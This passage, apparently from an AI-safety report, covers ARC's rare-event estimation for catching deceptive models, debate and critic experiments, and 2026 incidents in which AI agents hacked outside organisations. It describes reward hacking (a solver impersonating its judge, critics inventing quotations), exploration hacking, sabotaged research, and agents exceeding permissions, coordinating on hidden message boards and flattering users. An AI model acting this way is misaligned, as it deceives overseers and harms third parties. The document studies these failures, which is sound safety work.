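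This result was awkward for ARC because the winning methods are a form of the search it hoped to avoid. Wu and Hilton note that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training. They remain interested in extrapolation because it could work when no search can. If a model outputs a standard cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random still gives an estimate of that output's probability. In Redwood's example, finding an input whose hash begins with 80 zeros takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts on average, yet it is easy to calculate that a random input has a chance of 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 10⁻²⁴.

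The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton penalize an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. The methods often returned zero, which would get an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers for other tokens.

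Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those answers in deployment. They reused the same models and inputs with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so the estimates needed no rescaling. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method never did, but its estimates were generally too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

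They also tested a new method that searches among possible activations instead of inputs. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If half the activations pass each of 30 thresholds, the estimate is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

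A developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates probabilities, but only up to a point. If the method overestimates the rarest events most, a benign model will look more dangerous than it is, and the gap that would expose a deceptive model will shrink. The comparison is also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves the "true" figure uncertain by roughly half.

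This work is far from estimating the risk of a real catastrophe. In both experiments, the input tokens were chosen independently, unlike those in real text. Developers could use a filter to block a single output token they feared, but Wu and Hilton note that the behaviour people worry about probably involves long stretches of text or interaction with the outside world. One could still define such an event formally, for example by asking a second model whether the first one's code contains a bug.

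### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more definite goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents it as the conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that reasons from the structure of the computation should be able to estimate it at least as well in about the same time. The algorithm may receive a short explanation of that structure as advice.

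The formal version treats the model and the detector as a single function M_θ with parameters θ. This function takes a context c and an input x, both random strings of bits. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G, and that every choice of θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is about as long as 1/ε² runs of the model.
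2. Averaged over contexts c, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(c, x) over inputs x. In symbols, E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is "mechanistic".

The second condition limits the error to what random sampling would give. The average of n random samples has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by n, so a tolerance of ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples. The context c is there to prevent cheating, because if G had to estimate only one number, the explanation could just contain that number.

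ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture is not yet a precise mathematical statement. Roughly, the estimator must not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose a function takes 20 bits, its structure suggests an average of zero, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the inputs it has checked and answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless it had an explanation for the pattern. The sampler may well be closer to the truth in this example, but a deceptive model exploits the same reasoning by behaving well whenever someone is checking.

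The argument for the conjecture is that large deviations from an estimate have explanations. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time, according to a rough calculation, but actually does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by random sampling takes about 10,000 trials. ARC expects some feature of the circuit to explain the difference. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible patterns. An estimator that identifies those bits can get the exact answer by checking every pattern, which takes about a tenth as many trials.

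Even if the principle is true, matching sampling is not enough to detect rare catastrophes. Estimating a small probability p from n samples gives an expected squared error of about p/n. An estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/n. If the probability is one in a trillion and there are a million samples, sampling has an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁸, while always outputting zero has a squared error of 10⁻²⁴. ARC therefore needs an estimator that does far better than sampling on trained networks. It expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to do this, because trained networks contain a lot of structure, but this is a hope that the principle doesn't guarantee.

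The explanation also has to be findable, so ARC proposes a second version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, the total computing time would double, which ARC would consider well worthwhile to avoid catastrophe. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the estimator has to be able to use it.

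### What ARC has solved so far

ARC's results are strongest for problems that are furthest from a trained language model.

| Problem | Theory | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random half-spaces and related problems | ARC reports a solution | Competitive with sampling on half-spaces |
| Wide networks with random weights | A result that beats sampling | Beats sampling |
| Two-layer networks with a trained second layer | Partial progress by late 2025 | None reported |
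| Trained language models | Conjecture only | Extrapolation lost to importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's small models |

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The first problem is to estimate the chance that a random direction lies in every one of a set of random half-spaces. With two half-spaces, the chance averages a quarter, but for a particular pair it can be anywhere from zero to a half, depending on the angle between their boundaries. ARC's algorithm processes the half-spaces one at a time and keeps a simplified formula for the region that remains.

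The *ARC progress update* of November 2025 lists two other problems that the same approach solved. One is about how often a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, and the other is about a quantity called the permanent of a random matrix. ARC later extended this work into what it calls relatively general methods for estimating the average product of random functions. In the half-space problem, each function is 1 on the correct side of a boundary and 0 on the other, so their product is 1 only if the direction is on the correct side of every boundary.

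The second problem concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. In November 2025, ARC's algorithm was competitive with sampling in tests, but ARC had only a sketch of a proof. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that the algorithms outperform sampling both in theory and in tests. They did so across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the estimated probabilities got smaller, which is what estimating the chance of a catastrophe would require.

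According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method never runs the network. It uses statistics called cumulants, which include averages, variances and measures of how several quantities vary together. It starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and works out approximate ones for each layer in turn. This is easy for a single unit that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the unit's outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006.

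However, these networks are untrained. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, but training produces very unusual weights. ARC does not expect the same method to work even when only the second of two layers is trained, because the statistics the method leaves out may then be the important ones.

In 2026 ARC opened the problem of random networks to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper and describes the ultimate goal of handling trained networks as "remarkably hard". One contestant's report from August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), claims a score about 25% better than the baseline on 100 networks with 16 layers. The entry averages two estimates, giving 75% of the weight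 to a layer-by-layer calculation and 25% to random sampling. If the claim holds up, it is useful evidence about accuracy, but the entry is not mechanistic in ARC's sense because the sampled part relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

One contest entrant would have been more motivated by trained networks, where different techniques should apply. ARC is betting that methods for random networks will provide a foundation for work on trained ones. Starting there is sensible, but success on random networks is only weak evidence that the methods will work on trained ones, because a random network almost certainly has no hidden plan to find.

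### Whether the task is possible

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who contributed to the theory behind Wu and Hilton's experiment, examined several obstacles to ARC's agenda in a sequence of posts, which ARC publicised on its site. *A Mike's-Eye View* replies that the sequence predates most of the work on the matching sampling principle, so it leaves out much of what ARC now considers central. This is fair regarding the methods, but ARC's own documents describe several obstacles that the newer results have not removed.

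In complexity theory, accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, so it is almost certainly infeasible in the worst case. ARC imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. If each clause of the formula involves three different variables, a random input satisfies any given clause with probability 7/8. Treating three such clauses as independent gives (7/8)³, or 67%. In ARC's example the true figure is 62.5%, because the clauses share variables. The error is small here, but it can be enormous for a long formula chosen to have an unusual number of solutions.

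ARC answers that an estimator needs only as much information as was used to produce the model. If the formula is random, the simple calculation is a reasonable estimate. If training selected the formula for a special property, the information that would correct the estimate was available during training, and a parallel process might be able to record it. ARC therefore wants to build explanations during training.

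Cryptography provides another reason. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does on each input. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that analysing the finished weights of a model scrambled in this way would be hopeless. ARC's answer is again to watch the training process, which an outside auditor who received only the finished weights could not do.

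ARC has made little progress on this plan so far. According to the same account, ARC has no complete way to describe structure, or to use structure that someone has pointed out. It doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and the account adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Distribution shift would remain a problem even with a perfect estimator, because the estimate applies only to the chosen distribution D. Suppose a deceptive model waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to publish. The solution might have a probability of 10⁻²⁴ under D, but once it is in the news, the model may see it every day. ARC suggests making D broader, for example by adding noise to the training inputs. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs would include the trigger, but nearly everything else in it would be gibberish.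 ARC acknowledges that its suggestions will not detect every deceptive model.

In principle, estimation could do more here than an attacker can. A footnote in the *ARC progress update* describes a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of a very large number that nobody knows how to factor. ARC wants D to be able to represent inputs containing those factors, so that developers could train the behaviour away without finding them. But someone still has to think of including such inputs. ARC eventually hopes to understand which inputs to expect as well as the AI does, but it has no method for this yet.

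Even ordinary inputs are hard to predict, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning such facts from samples, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers but nothing has shaped the world to do so. This seems reasonable for homework requests but less so for requests from attackers, who choose their inputs with the model in mind. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

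In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he became ARC's executive director again, Christiano gives odds on two bets that its agenda depends on. He thinks it very likely that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself, and he gives this less than even odds. He notes that people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a given kind of mathematics problem but cannot yet predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

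He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he regards ARC's approach as the most promising single backup. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

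## Experiments on errors that reviewers cannot easily recognise

Even when stakes are low, a larger sample or more retraining will not correct misleading research results that reviewers approve, so developers have to test the reviewers as well as the system.

These experiments need questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not. Experimenters might hide a text from the judges, recruit judges from outside the field, or have a weaker AI model judge a stronger one. They then give the judges some help, ask for verdicts and measure how often the verdicts are correct. In a version called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022, a weaker group of people uses a model to try to match the performance of a stronger group.

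Researchers have repeatedly studied debate as a scalable oversight method for helping reviewers. In debate, two AI systems argue and a judge rewards the more convincing one. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Experimenters often compare it with consultancy, in which a single expert consultant argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the version that Michael and colleagues used in 2023, where the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. In a later comparison that the paper cites, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

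### Early debate experiments

In the first experiments, short debates about difficult reading-comprehension questions did not make human judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues then gave the debaters a story that the judge could not read. Debate worked when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that, in the same kind of set-up, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win such debates, which also improved the judges' accuracy.

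When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate without a hidden text, judges who read a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question without one.

The hidden text may explain much of this difference. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives the judge a missing fact, which the judge may need little skill to use. A reviewer of safety research often has the code, the data and the write-up, and still misses the flaw. Experiments in which the judge can see everything are therefore closer to the problem Christiano isolated.

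### Judges who can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a stronger model write solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. A weaker model saw each problem and solution and decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution. In debate, a critic of the same strength also examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it. Neither the stronger model nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment, which makes this consultancy a fairer comparison for debate than the older kind.

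The score, called macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. Elasky and colleagues also examined a sample of transcripts to see how often the judge checked the solution itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
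|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

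Where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model to produce similar solutions, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what it had read instead of checking it. Because neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, the experiment cannot show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

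Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement did as well as those who saw the whole exchange. The experiment therefore supports getting an independent critique more than it supports debate itself.

### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

People often already have an opinion on a question, which a persuasive AI system might exploit. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and ten scientific or technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

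In the basic version, each participant chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of about 100 words. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it fell slightly, from about 51% to 49%.

The rise is statistically significant, but the final level of 57.6% is low. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points, so these judges may have ended up no better than chance. They also started below 50%, which left them more room to improve than the consultancy group had.

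Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold.

AI judges benefited much less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, and a small open model's fell from 72% to 48%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, it chose correctly 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, even though the debate included the case for the truth.

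People are too slow to judge every output in training. If developers use AI judges instead, they cannot assume that a method that helps people will also help those judges.

### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

In training, the model learns from every verdict, including mistaken ones. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed throughout. In the main comparison, they used the correct answers only for measurement.

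With the judge alone, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to write comments impersonating the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge also became more superficial, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that argued against each solution and was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. The gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This stability matters because developers without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked, so they could not stop training there.

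The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply helped in this case, whereas rebuttals did not help in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

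Kenton and colleagues think current models will hack the judge in debate training unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

They also trained critics on the correct answers to test whether those critics could convey what they had learned to the judge. One critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Another, rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict, improved only slowly. A critic's knowledge is therefore of limited use if the judge is too resistant to correction or too inconsistent to learn from it.

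### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A critic can also know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is. Beth Barnes described debate experiments in 2020 in which this happened. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can find the false one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest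 debater knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which one to challenge. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten again. Guessing at random, the honest debater has a one in 100,000 chance of picking the false claim in all five of the first five rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw:

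1. The prover answers the question and breaks the argument for its answer into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely the answer and the subclaims are to be true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on this subclaim.
4. In each round, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its earlier ones in the direction that the prover predicted. In the last round, a person's judgement takes the place of the estimator's probabilities.

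Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say, without contradiction, that the argument fails and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is nearly right, so it earns very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low with computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most sε when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, where s is fairly small.

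Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a stable argument, the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those have to be wrong before the majority disappears, so s is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has an s of 100, because even if each step has only a 1% chance of error, it can be certain that one of them is wrong. An honest prover that has only arguments like this may lose. The protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments, which is safe but makes it less useful. They suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for the rest.

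The estimator's computation also grows quickly with the number of subclaims. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is meant for arguments that split into only a few parts at each step.

The July 2026 version of the main theorem corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability. The corrected theorem shows that, on average over questions, the rewards favour correct answers, but it does not guarantee a correct verdict in every debate. This result is useful when stakes are low, but gives little assurance about a single decision that could be catastrophic. It also relies on human judgement in the last round, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems that still need work.

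### Random errors cancel, but shared errors add up

Systematic errors are much more dangerous than random ones when a system makes many decisions. If 10,000 errors of size 1 are each equally likely to point in either direction, they typically sum to about 100, which is the square root of 10,000. If they all point in the same direction, they sum to 10,000. Even if only 55% point the same way, the expected sum is 1,000.

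A panel of reviewers is more accurate than a single reviewer only if its members make different errors. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, however many reviewers there are.

Carro and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their panels of AI judges. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than three. In the seven-copy panels, judges with a correct minority answer abandoned it during discussion 16.5% of the time, while judges with a wrong minority answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, judges abandoned correct minority answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Discussion also made the mixed panels more accurate, but not the single-model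 panels.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how random AI models' errors are. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each task from the same model and split its error into bias squared and variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, while one whose answers keep changing has a lot of variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

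Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Question difficulty does not fully explain this, because the pattern also appeared when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

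Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Random errors are also easier to reduce. When the researchers averaged several attempts at the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

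Bias can cause most of the harm even when the random share of the error is large. Suppose that each decision is off by 0.1 in the same direction, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 1, so about 99% of the error is random by this measure. Over 10,000 decisions, however, the random part typically sums to about 100 and the bias to 1,000. The measure also doesn't show whether biases on different questions point in opposite directions and cancel.

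The results are even less informative about deliberate harm. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets and believe the training objective for these tasks was not seriously wrong. They worry that where the objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Reviewers who approve misleading research create such an objective. A model that deliberately sabotaged research could also vary its methods, introducing a bug in one project and choosing a bad comparison in the next. Its behaviour would look inconsistent, even though every error made the successor look safer than it was.

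### Models that avoid the behaviour that training would reinforce

Exploration hacking is possible even when verdicts are accurate, because verdicts can reinforce good behaviour only if the model sometimes tries it. In a debate, for example, a critic might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training could then converge and look complete even though better play was possible.

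Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of whether training can overcome resistance by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than an ordinary solver's, but training brought it to about the same peak, with or without a critic. They attribute this to the solver learning to ignore the instruction, since solving the problem was an easier way to win.

This outcome shows that rewards can override an instruction in a prompt. A model might be harder to change if it had acquired an aim in earlier training and understood that certain answers would lead developers to train that aim away. Kenton and colleagues left this kind of learned misbehaviour to later work.

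*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* acknowledges that its authors do not know how to guarantee adequate exploration. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it was not holding back. However, the opponent might also be holding back, particularly if both debaters are copies of the same model. The authors are still optimistic because showing that a model has not passed up much reward is a better-defined task than showing that it is not scheming, though doing so is useful only if the reward is mostly right.

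### Convincing but wrong safety research

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that the main danger is safety research that is convincing but wrong. This can happen even if no model is deceptive. If developers train AI systems on reviewers' approval, they reward research that convinces the reviewers, whether or not it is correct. Reviewers who share a blind spot will miss the same errors, and developers may then rely on the flawed results and release an unsafe successor. Adding more reviewers with the same training would not catch the problem, and no dramatic event would warn anyone of it.

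Experimental evidence supports the first step. In Kenton and colleagues' comparison without a critic, the solver became more convincing as it became less accurate. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers.

The best reply is that checking research is usually easier than producing it. In every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the stronger model succeeded more often at checking answers (76 to 91%) than at solving problems (60 to 74%). Outsiders can also test parts of much safety research by rerunning the code, repeating an experiment, or trying a detection method on a model in which they have planted a flaw. Developers can also choose which questions the AI works on. The safety case sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements and limits its AI researcher to a field where the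 authors expect people to have less systematic bias.

This reply is stronger for individual results than for the conclusions people draw from them. Outsiders could replicate every experiment in a research programme, and the programme could still have measured something that doesn't matter for the next model. The advantage in checking was also not enough in two of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings, where the judge gained nothing from a critic. The danger's seriousness therefore depends on how much of the case for a new system's safety rests on results that outsiders can check. Whether it is the main danger also depends on how likely deliberate sabotage is, which none of these experiments measured.

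### Questions to which nobody holds the answer

Researchers could score the judges in these experiments using test programs, answer keys or established facts. Nobody has an equivalent way to check whether an alignment method will still work on a much more capable system.

One substitute is to plant known flaws in real research and count how many the reviewers find. This would give a useful estimate of how often reviewers catch flaws of that kind. But people can plant only the flaws they can think of, and others may be much harder to notice.

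Researchers can also use disagreement between reviewers to calculate a minimum error rate. If two reviewers reach opposite verdicts on 20% of research results, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The true rate could be far higher, because the reviewers do not disagree about flawed results that they both approve.

Without experiments on errors that reviewers cannot easily recognise, developers have to assume that what works on mathematics and programming also works on harder and less clear-cut questions. Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective truth to refer to, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive. Researchers can test the assumption only on questions whose answers eventually become known, because they need those answers to score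 the judges.

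## What incidents in deployed systems show

Christiano's bound depends on how much harm one decision can do (ρ) and how many decisions a system makes before a correction takes effect (k). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and the timelines of these incidents give some observed values for both. The companies were running the agents internally, without the safeguards that released models usually have, but the systems the agents broke into were in real use.

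### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share machine-learning models and datasets. OpenAI agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had removed the attacker from its systems and replaced the affected credentials, but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

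OpenAI got an alert about unusual activity in its systems on 19 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), investigators connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and started containment the same day. By 23 July they had shut down the family of research models that was mainly responsible, except for one version that they found and shut down on 29 July.

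Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 700 agents in the attack. They had spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR, which tests AI models.

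The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets.

Nine days understates the delay, because OpenAI had seen warnings much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents that should have been isolated left notes for each other. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, after another alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the same cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs. OpenAI agrees that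 some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI made one correction before the attack. On 5 July, it took offline the software service that the agents were misusing and revoked their credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and built a new message board. The correction lasted about three days because the company had repaired the service without changing the agents' behaviour.

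### The Medicare portal and the Claude incidents

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
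- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- The agency's security staff saw the email on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They had begun repairs by 14 September and confirmed the flaw the next day.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records or other personal information. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. In testimony covered by Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

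*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. It published its account on 30 July.

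The harm varied between the three incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

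### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best-known diffuse failure unfolded over a much shorter period. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

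About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time, so the updated model probably sent at least hundreds of millions of replies. Nobody has measured the total harm, but the update could be low-stakes for most users and high-stakes for a few. A few days of flattery did little damage to most people, but a single reply that encouraged a dangerous decision could badly hurt someone in a mental health crisis.

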